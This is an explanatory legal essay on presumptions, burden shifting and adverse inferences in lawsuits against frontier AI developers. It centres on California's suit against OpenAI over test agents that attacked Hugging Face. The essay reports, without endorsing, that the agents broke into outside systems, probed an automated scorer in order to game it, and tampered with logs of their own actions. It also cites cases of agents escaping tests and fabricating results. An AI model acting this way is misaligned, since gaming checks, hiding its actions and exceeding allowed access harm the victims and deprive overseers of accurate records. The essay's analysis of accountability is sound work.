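# Evidentiary presumptions and burden shifting in frontier AI governance

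## How burdens of proof work and what outsiders cannot see

Evidentiary presumptions and burden shifting are legal rules that decide who loses when the evidence on a point is missing or evenly balanced. A rebuttable presumption makes a court accept one fact once a party has proved another, unless the opponent counters it with evidence. Burden shifting moves the job of proving a point, or producing evidence on it, from one party to the other. Courts and legislatures have long used both where one side holds most of the evidence, as in suits over drugs, vaccines and defective products. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in that position because usually only they hold their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), training records, test results and activity logs.

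### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that hundreds of AI agents (programs that use a model and tools to carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked the platform for about two and a half days while OpenAI was testing them. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He pleads these allegations on "information and belief", which means that he believes them but does not know them first-hand. It is undisputed that OpenAI's models carried out the attack during an internal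 evaluation, as OpenAI (2026) itself announced on July 21.

The complaint goes well beyond July. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". He contrasts this with the 27 incidents the company had disclosed publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). His office had served a subpoena on September 30. He alleges that OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is right, California has little more than a count, which doesn't show how many of the incidents were trivial, how many involved other people's computers, or whether they share a cause.

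Bonta makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares and lets a state act before the harm it fears has happened. He wants restitution, the surrender of profits, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and court orders that would make OpenAI stop the practices and abate the nuisance. The penalties may matter least. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be $400,000. A court might well count differently, but the orders and the surrender of profits seem to be the remedies that could change how OpenAI works.

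OpenAI rejects the accusation of secrecy. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a fuller statement, the company pointed to its published technical report, a separate independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organizations and a new framework for disclosing misaligned behavior (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general's office. The accusation and OpenAI's response could both be accurate, because a company can publish a great deal while still choosing what to publish.

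### What a claimant must prove, and who holds the evidence

An attorney general who asks for penalties and an injunction does not have to trace a loss to a particular victim, but a private claimant who sues for damages does. She relies on tort law, the mostly judge-made rules under which people recover for harm that others wrongly cause. She has to prove these elements: that the developer owed her a duty of care; that it breached that duty, or its product was defective; that its system, and not somebody else's, was the source of the harm; that systems of that kind can cause harm of that kind (general causation); that this one caused hers (specific causation); and that she suffered damage. Courts often treat source as part of specific causation, but with AI it deserves separate treatment because a claimant can have excellent evidence of what happened to her and no evidence of whose model caused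 it.

#### Duty

Duty is the easiest element for the plaintiff to establish. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain that the law already requires everyone to take reasonable care toward people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. In one of their hypothetical cases, written two years before the Hugging Face attack, researchers are testing a model's capabilities when a harmful program it has written escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought it plausible that existing law would make such a developer liable. Courts typically refuse damages for injuries that nobody could have expected, but the evidence on foreseeability is largely public. Experts and the companies themselves have published warnings about these dangers, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks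 for nearly a decade. It remains unsettled how courts will define the duty of a company that builds general-purpose models, and van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the question in 2024. A presumption about facts does not resolve that legal uncertainty.

#### Breach or defect

Anyone can see some evidence of breach, such as the violation of a safety statute or a failure to follow industry standards, both of which courts weigh heavily, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. The rest concerns what the developer's staff knew and decided, and in the Hugging Face case the most damaging evidence of this kind came from OpenAI itself. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents, and on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).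 The attack peaked two weeks later. The public knows about the June alert because OpenAI described it in its August 26 technical report, where the company also conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A claimant would want to read the alert, the messages between the staff on call, and the rules they were supposed to follow. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, listed some of what was still missing in August. OpenAI had not published the prompt that its researchers gave the agents. It had commissioned an analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, but had asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13, which excludes the June 27 alert. The independent investigation therefore covers the agents' behavior in the critical week, but the public still depends on OpenAI's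 own account of the decision most relevant to negligence.

Accounts differ even on how OpenAI found out. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The two accounts may be compatible, since Hugging Face had published news of the intrusion five days before that statement, but a court would need the logs to decide whether OpenAI monitored its tests with reasonable care.

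A coalition of Republican state attorneys general has come close to listing this evidence. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that they told OpenAI to preserve its internal communications, its data on the intrusion and on the unreleased model involved, and material on how it discovered the incident. They also asked about earlier intrusions and any case in which a model had left notes for future versions of itself. Courts can order a company to hand over such records and can penalize it for losing them, but this helps only a claimant who has already sued the right company.

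#### Source

Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. It is an AI company, it caught the intrusion with its own AI tools, and its staff analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous agent system had run the whole operation, but the company could not tell which model had powered it. The disclosure named two possibilities, a hosted model that someone had jailbroken (manipulated into ignoring its safety rules) or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both were wrong, because the attacker was a set of models being tested inside a leading American lab.

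OpenAI identified the source of the attack, but it took some days. According to Forlini's timeline, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An internal OpenAI tool raised an alert on July 19. The company found evidence against its own agents on July 20 and publicly took responsibility the next day. If the tool had not raised the alert, or if OpenAI had been less forthcoming, Hugging Face might have had a complete record of the attack without knowing whom to sue.

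Ordinary victims would do worse. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. Victims also cannot work out which developer is responsible by assuming that only one has misbehaving agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases, spread over several big developers, of agents that defied what their users wanted, escaped from a test or fabricated results. Identifying the AI system is not always difficult, though. People generally know which chatbot they were talking to, and Boone counts at least eight states already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to children and vulnerable adults.

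#### General causation

In a suit over a chemical, general causation means that the substance can cause the claimant's disease at all. The July incident more or less established the equivalent for cyberattacks by AI agents, and OpenAI itself concluded that capabilities seen in tests carry over to real systems. For harms that no model has yet caused, the best evidence will often be capability tests that the developer runs on its own models and might not publish.

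An outsider needs access to the model to run such a test independently. The more capable of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. After the incident, the company deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, is now on sale, but the public version is a poor substitute for what OpenAI was testing. In the evaluation, the models ran without OpenAI's production safeguards, and some were allowed far more reasoning before acting than any customer gets. If an expert witness tried the public version and got a refusal, that would show very little. METR has asked that outside investigators be able to run the models actually involved and analyze their training data, which seems the right request for this element.

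#### Specific causation

Once the source is known, a claimant in negligence still has to show that the developer's carelessness caused her loss. If staff had stopped the evaluation on June 27, they might have prevented the attack by keeping the agents from reaching Hugging Face, or the next test run might have produced the same behavior. The evidence for either possibility is in transcripts of what the agents did and records of how OpenAI trained them.

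Outsiders needed those transcripts to understand why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July OpenAI said its models had done so to obtain the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood then received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Forlini reports that they concluded the agents could already produce answers to every task and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest work. A system that cheats may have different defects from one that organizes to hide its cheating, and different precautions would have stopped them. The better explanation came five weeks after the first, and only because OpenAI chose to share the transcripts.

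METR and Redwood also found that the agents had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. This complicates the usual assumption that the developer knows what happened and the claimant does not. The developer's records may sometimes be wrong, and in those cases a rule that pressures the company to hand them over will not produce a true account.

#### Damage

The victim normally has the better evidence here. Hugging Face knew which machines it had rebuilt and which credentials it had replaced, and it reported that the attacker had accessed five customer datasets. But some victims hear of their loss only from the developer. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account at a service that OpenAI's report did not name. OpenAI says it has notified the organizations affected,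 but nobody outside the company can check that the list is complete.

### The two burdens, and the devices that change them

On each element the claimant carries two burdens, both confusingly called "the burden of proof". The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for the court to consider the point. If she brings too little, the judge decides the point against her without sending it to the jury. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the jury undecided. The usual civil standard in the United States is the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely true than not, so the party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

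*Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume*, an article for practicing lawyers, explains that the claimant traditionally carries both burdens because a person who sues is disturbing the natural order of things, and because whoever alleges a fact should suffer the consequences of failing to prove it. That is a sensible default where both sides can get at the facts. It is much less persuasive where the claimant fails to prove a fact because only the defendant has the evidence, and this is the usual argument for the devices below.

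Suppose the claimant can prove one fact (the trigger) and wants the court to accept another. The weakest device is a permissive inference, which lets the jury draw the conclusion but does not require it. Adverse inferences usually work this way, so jurors may conclude that missing or withheld evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence. A rebuttable presumption is stronger because the court must accept the second fact unless the opponent rebuts it. Under the Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, if the opponent brings no adequate evidence, the presumed fact "must be deemed proved". A conclusive presumption cannot be rebutted. If a statute conclusively presumed that every developer that deleted its logs was the source of an intrusion, the legislature would in effect have changed the elements of the claim by making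 the deletion itself the ground of liability.

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution, so the claimant does not have to prove breach. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but they warn that judges are quite hesitant to add to the list. Product liability law also has strict elements, but its application to AI depends on whether courts classify software as a product. In 2024, they usually did not unless the software came inside a physical object. Strict liability is appealing when evidence is hidden because it makes much of that evidence irrelevant, including the on-call messages of June 27, but the claimant must still prove causation. It would not have helped Hugging Face on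 July 16, because Hugging Face had no defendant.

### How good an answer defeats a presumption

A statute that creates a "rebuttable presumption" without further detail leaves open the important question of how strong the rebuttal must be. Two Harvard scholars of evidence are associated with the two main answers.

On the late nineteenth-century view associated with James Bradley Thayer, a presumption shifts only the burden of production. It disappears once the opponent offers evidence that a reasonable jury could believe, so lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. Edmund Morgan, writing some decades later, thought this made presumptions far too easy to defeat, because lawmakers create them for reasons of fairness and policy that still apply after a witness has denied something. On Morgan's view, a presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the opponent has to convince the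 jury that the presumed fact is false.

Congress sided mostly with Thayer. Federal Rule of Evidence 301, as printed in Justia's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, puts on the opponent "the burden of producing evidence to rebut the presumption" but leaves the burden of persuasion on the party who had it originally. The legal handbook chapter *Federal Rules of Evidence Approach* (2014) cautiously reads this as the bursting bubble theory. Minnesota's rule is similar, and the drafters' comment in the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* calls a presumption simply a procedural device that satisfies the burden of producing evidence. In Idaho, the opponent needs only evidence that would permit reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact does not exist.

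Once the opponent offers contrary evidence, the facts that triggered the presumption remain in evidence, and the jury can still reason from them. The congressional committee that settled the wording of Rule 301 explained that at this point a judge may no longer tell jurors that they may "presume" the fact, but may tell them that they may "infer" it. Laboratorium's blog post *Splitting Hairs* (2004) quotes the passage, and its title suggests that the blogger finds the distinction trivial. As a compromise, the Indiana Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* does not shift the burden of persuasion but gives the presumption "continuing effect even though contrary evidence is received".

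Suppose a state passes a law to help victims of AI-driven intrusions. If a victim proves that a developer was running agents capable of the intrusion at the time and kept no complete log of them, the court presumes that those agents did it. A payroll company sues a developer under this law and proves both facts. The developer's only witness, an engineer, testifies that the agents ran in a test environment with no connection to the outside world. The payroll company has never seen that environment and has no evidence to contradict her.

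Without the engineer's evidence, the payroll company would win the point under either Thayer's view or Morgan's. With it, the presumption disappears under Thayer's view, because a reasonable jury could believe her. The judge then asks whether the two trigger facts are enough by themselves for a jury to find that these agents did it. If they are not, the developer wins the point without the jury deciding it. If they are, the case goes to the jury, and jurors who cannot make up their minds must find for the developer. Under Morgan's view, the case goes to the jury even if the trigger facts are not enough by themselves, and undecided jurors must find for the payroll company.

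The two views lead to the same verdict when jurors lean either way. Jurors who put the probability that the developer's agents did it at 60 percent will find for the payroll company on both views, and jurors who put it at 40 percent will find for the developer on both. The verdicts differ when jurors are at exactly 50 percent or don't know, and not knowing is much more common, especially when the logs are gone. The larger difference comes earlier, when a judge following Thayer can end the case on the word of a witness whom the claimant cannot test. If a legislature wrote the presumption because the developer holds all the evidence, the presumption would then fail for the same reason.

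Morgan's view also has a drawback: a developer loses whenever it cannot prove a negative, even if the reason is not its fault. Its agents may have altered the logs, for example, as OpenAI's did. The harsher the rule, the more important it is that the fact triggering the presumption is good evidence of the developer's responsibility.

Rule 301 will not settle which view applies in most suits over AI harm. It yields to any federal statute that provides otherwise, so Congress could write a Morgan-style presumption for AI. Tort claims almost always arise under state law, and for state-law claims, state law governs the effect of a presumption even in federal court, under the provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Rule 302*. California, where Bonta filed, uses both views. Its Evidence Code divides rebuttable presumptions into those that affect the burden of producing evidence and those that affect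 the burden of proof, and puts a presumption in the second group if it serves some public policy beyond helping to decide the case at hand. A presumption that lawmakers wrote to make AI developers more careful would probably belong to the second group, but a drafter who wants that result would do better to write it into the statute.

### Which device could supply which missing proof

| Element | What the claimant tends to lack | Device that could supply it |
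| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | Little, since this is mainly a question of law | A statute that defines the duty |
| Breach or defect | Internal alerts, staff decisions, test settings | An inference or rebuttable presumption of fault from an unexplained failure; or strict liability, which removes the need to prove breach |
| Source | Logs that tie the harm to one developer's model | A shifted burden, under which each developer whose system could have done it must show that its own did not |
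| General causation | Capability tests and access to unreleased models | A list, fixed by law, of harms that courts accept such systems can cause |
| Specific causation | Agent transcripts and training records | A rebuttable presumption of causation once the claimant proves a set of listed facts |
| Damage | Usually nothing, unless only the developer knows of the intrusion | None needed after harm; before harm, a rule that the developer must prove safety |
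| Any element on which the developer has lost or withheld records | The records themselves | An adverse inference |

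## Obtaining a developer's records and drawing inferences when they are missing

Claimants can ask for an adverse inference without waiting for new legislation, because judges have allowed such inferences for three centuries. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to have it valued. The apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh it and returned only the empty socket. Nobody could prove at trial how good the stones had been. The judge told the jurors to presume that the jewel was of the finest quality and award damages on that basis, unless the goldsmith produced it and showed otherwise.

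The U.S. Supreme Court approved similar reasoning in *Clifton v. United States* (1846), a customs case. The government had shown good grounds for suspecting fraud and had given the importer notice to produce his account books. If he withheld them, the jury could presume that they would have hurt his case.

The goldsmith and the importer each had the evidence and chose not to show it. A frontier developer that produces no records may also be withholding them, or it may have deleted its logs or never recorded any. The law treats these situations very differently, and a claimant often can't tell which one she faces.

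### The steps before a sanction

A statute or a company's own policy may require it to keep certain records long before any dispute. Once the company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, it has a separate duty to preserve whatever is relevant. A preservation notice, such as the one Republican attorneys general sent OpenAI, makes it hard for the recipient to claim later that it did not foresee the suit.

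A developer that violates a record-keeping law does not automatically violate its duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. The committee notes on the federal sanctions rule, reprinted in EDRM's *Rule 37*, explain that record-keeping laws often serve purposes unrelated to the lawsuit at hand. A legislature that wants AI logs to be available to injured people should therefore write that purpose into the statute.

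After suing, the claimant requests specific documents. The developer can object that the request is too broad or would expose trade secrets, and the judge can address the trade secret objection with a protective order, which limits who sees the material and how they may use it. If the developer still withholds documents, the claimant asks for an order compelling production. Under the federal rule, an "evasive or incomplete" response counts as a failure to respond. The court can generally impose the severe sanctions for refusal only when the developer disobeys the order. State courts have their own versions of these steps, and California's version applies to the California Attorney General's dispute with OpenAI over subpoenas.

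### When the developer has destroyed the records

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers lost electronic information, and nearly everything a claimant would want from an AI company is electronic. The rule applies only if the party should have kept the information for litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". An adverse inference, dismissal or default judgment over the loss requires a finding by the judge or jury that the party acted with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation".

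Until 2015 the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether losing evidence through negligence could justify an adverse inference. The First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits accepted that it could, according to the Judicature article *Rule 37(e)* (2015). The committee that drafted the rule rejected that view for electronic records. It reasoned that people who destroy evidence on purpose probably expect it to hurt their case, whereas careless people lose helpful and harmful evidence alike.

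The committee was right about what a lost record is likely to have contained. But when a developer carelessly loses the logs of its most dangerous tests, the loss is also evidence about how it runs those tests, whatever the logs held. Under the rule, a judge may let the parties present evidence about the loss and let jurors weigh it with everything else, as long as she does not invite them to infer that the records were unfavorable.

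Proving intent is hard, as the Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) illustrates. Richard Hoffer alleged that police officers in Yonkers, New York, had used excessive force, including a taser, while he lay face down. The officer with the taser testified that he had used it twice, that each use generates a video, and that the first video "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend testified that she had seen another officer holding a USB drive and had heard that officer say it showed everything the police did and nothing Hoffer did. The trial judge still refused to give the jury an adverse inference instruction. He doubted that the first video had ever existed, and he thought a cover-up was less likely because the officers had been open about using the taser twice. Hoffer lost at trial and on appeal. The appeals court held that a claimant has to prove intent only by a preponderance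 of the evidence, but that losing evidence negligently, or even knowingly, does not justify the instruction.

A claimant against an AI developer would face the same difficulty with automatic deletion. If a company's systems erase agent transcripts every 30 days, evidence can be lost without anyone deciding to destroy it. Under the committee's notes, such routine, good-faith operation counts in the company's favor, although the company may have to pause the deletion once it expects a lawsuit.

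A developer's own AI agents may also tamper with its records, as OpenAI's agents did with the logs of their actions in the Hugging Face attack. Rule 37(e) does not apply to losses that happen despite reasonable precautions, and the committee gave malicious software as an example. It added that courts may need to consider how far the party knew of the risk and guarded against it. After METR and Redwood's findings, a large developer could hardly say that the risk was unknown. But the claimant would still have to prove that the developer itself intended to deprive someone of the evidence, and an agent that hides its actions from its developer is not carrying out that intent.

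Claimants who cannot prove that a developer intended to deprive them of evidence may still get a milder remedy than an adverse inference. FBT Gibbons' *Unintentional Consequences* describes a case in Maryland's federal court in which the judge found "obvious deficiencies in the preservation process" but no intent to deprive. The judge refused the adverse inference but found some prejudice and allowed a milder remedy.

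### When the developer refuses to produce them

A claimant does not have to prove intent to deprive when a developer refuses to hand over a record. If the developer has the record at trial and fails to present it, the judge can still give the traditional instruction on missing evidence, which Rule 37(e) does not affect. If the developer has disobeyed an order to produce, Rule 37(b) allows the judge to take the disputed facts as established, bar the developer from contesting them, strike its pleadings or enter judgment against it. Suppose a developer disobeys an order to hand over its on-call staff's messages from the day they let a test continue. The judge could take it as established that the staff knew the agents were attacking outsiders. This is stronger than an adverse inference because the jury would have to accept that fact.

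A developer might object that deciding facts this way denies it due process. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that objection in *Hammond Packing Co. v. Arkansas* (1909). Arkansas had sued a meatpacking company under an antitrust statute, and the company refused outright to produce the books and witnesses the state asked for. The trial court struck out the company's answer and entered a $10,000 judgment against it. The Supreme Court had held in *Hovey v. Elliott* (1897) that judges may not refuse to hear a defendant simply to punish him for disobedience. But in *Hammond* it upheld the judgment because a legislature may presume that a refusal to produce material evidence is "an admission of the want of merit in the asserted defense". The justices relied on the Arkansas court's assurance that an honest effort to comply would have been enough.

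The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to Rule 37 in *Insurance Corp. of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée* (1982). A mining company had sued a group of foreign insurers in Pennsylvania and requested copies of their policies to show that they did enough business there for the court to have jurisdiction. The insurers objected that the request was burdensome, then that their brokers had the documents, and then offered to open some 4 million files for inspection in London. More than two years after the first request, the judge warned that he would assume jurisdiction unless they complied within 60 days, and he did so when they failed to comply. The Supreme Court upheld his decision because the insurers' behavior supported the presumption that their objection to jurisdiction lacked merit, and because the sanction was just and concerned the issue on which they had withheld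 evidence. By that test, a judge could presume that a developer's monitoring was poor if the developer withheld its monitoring logs, but could not use the same refusal to set the size of the claimant's loss.

These decisions give legislators a lot of room to write presumptions against developers that refuse to produce evidence. Under the European Union's revised product liability rules, a product is already presumed defective if the defendant disobeys a disclosure order. The decisions give much less support to a presumption against a developer that never had the record, since inability to produce evidence is an excuse under *Hammond Packing*.

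### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The best-known recent test of these rules is the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, which now combines 16 lawsuits, according to the National Law Review (2026). The plaintiffs asked for records of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI proposed to search a sample and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' work, but on November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million logs in the sample. In December, she refused to reconsider because OpenAI had raised no new facts, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

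Wang reasoned that even conversations containing none of the plaintiffs' content could bear on OpenAI's fair use defense. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three privacy safeguards that satisfied her: the plaintiffs would get 20 million logs out of tens of billions, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order already governed how the parties could use evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her orders in early January 2026. He found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The rejection of OpenAI's search matters for safety claims too, because if a developer searches its own agent transcripts for misconduct, the claimant sees only what the developer thought to look for.

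In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal and another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, but she put off deciding a request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the news organizations accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They argued that an employee's deposition contradicted the company's earlier claims, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

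These are one side's allegations, and even if they were all true, the law would treat them differently from one another. To get an adverse inference from the deleted logs, the plaintiffs would need to prove that OpenAI intended to deprive them of the evidence. On the search tools, the court would consider whether OpenAI gave false or incomplete answers about something it still had.

The protective order worked here by removing OpenAI's best reason for refusing. But the Times needed nearly two years from filing suit to get the first order for the 20 million logs, and an individual suing over an injury would struggle to litigate for that long.

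### How much a refusal proves

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a developer's incident record is damaging. She also thinks that developers withhold damaging records 80 percent of the time and harmless ones 40 percent of the time, because even an innocent company worries about trade secrets and its customers' privacy. Of 100 such developers, 30 have damaging records and 24 of those withhold them. The other 70 have harmless records, and 28 of those withhold them. So 24 of the 52 developers that withhold their records, or 46 percent, have damaging ones. The refusal raises the judge's estimate, but not above the 50 percent needed to meet the preponderance standard.

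Now suppose she issues a protective order that protects trade secrets and privacy. Developers with harmless records then have little reason to refuse, and only 10 percent of them, or 7 of the 70, still do. If developers with damaging records refuse as often as before, they make up 24 of the 31 that refuse, or 77 percent.

A refusal's likelihood ratio measures how strongly it suggests that the record is damaging. The ratio is the probability of a refusal if the record is damaging divided by the probability of a refusal if it is harmless. The protective order raises this ratio from 2 to 8. The new odds equal the starting odds multiplied by the ratio, so if the starting probability of a damaging record is 30 percent (odds of 3 to 7), the ratio must exceed 7/3, or about 2.3, to make a damaging record more likely than not.

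| Situation | Chance at the start that the record is damaging | Chance of withholding or loss if damaging | Chance of withholding or loss if harmless | Likelihood ratio | Chance afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal without a protective order | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.46 |
| Refusal despite a protective order | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Refusal despite a protective order, with little prior suspicion | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.47 |
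| Careless loss | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.30 |

The numbers are invented, but they help explain several features of the law. Losing records through carelessness does not change the probability, which is why the committee required intent. When the judge begins with little suspicion, even a refusal that is strong evidence is not enough, so it mattered in *Clifton* that the government had shown grounds for suspecting fraud before it relied on the missing books.

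A heavier penalty for withholding cannot replace a protective order. If it halved the rate of withholding for all developers alike, refusals would be rarer, but each one would be just as strong evidence as before that the record is damaging. The 77 percent is only the probability that the record is damaging, and a record that is damaging on negligence may not help to prove causation.

### Why developers do not simply disclose

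According to a well-known economic argument, companies will reveal even unflattering information without legal pressure. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose every developer has run a safety test with a score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally common, and any developer can prove its score at no cost. If everyone stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 50, so every developer with a score above 50 would do better by disclosing. Outsiders would then know that the silent developers had scored below 50 and would assume 25, so those above 25 would disclose too. The next assumption would be 12.5, and so on, in a process economists call unravelling, until outsiders took silence to mean a score of 0.

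The argument holds only if outsiders know that the score exists. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when outsiders are unsure whether a company has any information, a company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no information. Suppose only three in four developers ran the test, and an untested developer would have scored 50 on average. Unravelling then stops at about 33, so tested developers with higher scores disclose them and those with lower scores stay silent. Half of the silent developers never ran the test, and the other half scored about 17 on average, so outsiders who assume a score of 33 for each silent developer are right on average. But they overrate a developer that scored 5 and underrate an untested one that would have scored 50.

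If outsiders were 99 percent sure that each developer had run the test, unravelling would continue down to about 9. Showing that a record exists can therefore create much of the pressure on a developer to release it. Hoffer lost partly because the judge was not convinced that a first video had ever existed.

### When nobody made the record

Rule 37(e) doesn't apply to a record that never existed, because nobody has lost it, and a judge can't usefully order a company to produce it. A legislature has to require the record in advance. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, published a model bill for state legislatures called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. Section 7(f) would require developers to keep, for at least six years after a model's "deployment or release", records of how the model behaved, who could override or shut it down, what tests found, and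 what incidents occurred. If a developer "fails to produce" such records for the relevant period, the court "may" draw an adverse inference.

The words "fails to produce" apply to a developer that deleted its logs, refused to hand them over or never made them, and the claimant does not have to prove intent. The clause would also cover logs that the developer's own agents had altered beyond use, if what remained no longer showed what the law requires. Because the clause treats an innocent loss like a deliberate one, it is open to the drafting committee's objection that losing records through carelessness is not evidence of what they contained. The institute could partly answer that "may" lets a judge decline to draw the inference. It could add that a company that fails to keep legally required records is at fault whatever they would have contained.

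The clause would let a judge use the inference only when assessing the bill's factors for deciding whether a model is defective, such as its controls, security and testing. It would not help a claimant prove whose model attacked her or that a defect caused her loss.

The clause is also unclear about models that a company uses only internally. The six years run from deployment or release, and OpenAI never meant to release the more capable of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. A claimant could argue that internal use counts as deployment, because the bill defines a "deployer" to include someone who uses a model for its own purposes. Legislators could resolve this by starting the six-year period when a test ends.

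Federal courts may pose a bigger problem. According to the committee's notes, Rule 37(e) "forecloses reliance on inherent authority or state law" in deciding when to use these measures against a party that has lost electronic records. A developer sued in federal court would argue that the claimant must prove intent to deprive, whatever section 7(f) provides. The claimant could answer that the federal rule does not cover records the developer never made, or deleted before it had reason to expect a lawsuit. She could also cite Federal Rule of Evidence 302, under which state law governs the effect of a presumption on a state-law claim. A drafter might avoid much of this dispute by writing the provision to presume a defect when required records are missing, without mentioning what the lost records contained.

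The clause could also require developers to keep too much. A broad reading of "logs of model behavior" might include every chatbot conversation, and keeping tens of billions of them for six years would create the kind of privacy problem that had to be worked around in the ChatGPT litigation. Keeping full logs of internal tests and autonomous agents, but only a sample of ordinary conversations, would preserve most of the records that matter for catastrophic risk while intruding much less on users' privacy.

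Some evidence is missing because of how companies train models, and better record-keeping would not supply it. In *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) discuss models trained on the output of earlier models. An author may not be able to trace her work through several generations of these models. They propose that once a court has found the first model's training unlawful, it should presume that models principally derived from that one are tainted too. A developer could rebut the presumption by proving an independent, lawful source. The rule would give companies a reason to document where their data came from, but only after someone has won a case about the first model.

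### What California's SB 53 adds

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to produce some records but imposes no general duty to keep logs. Large frontier developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. If they redact a published document, they must keep the unredacted text for five years. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

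The incident reports could become valuable evidence because they are written soon after the event, before any trial. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face would probably fall into neither category. A third category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that tampered with their logs during a cybersecurity test might qualify. But the developer is the first to judge whether the risk materially increased, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it did not.

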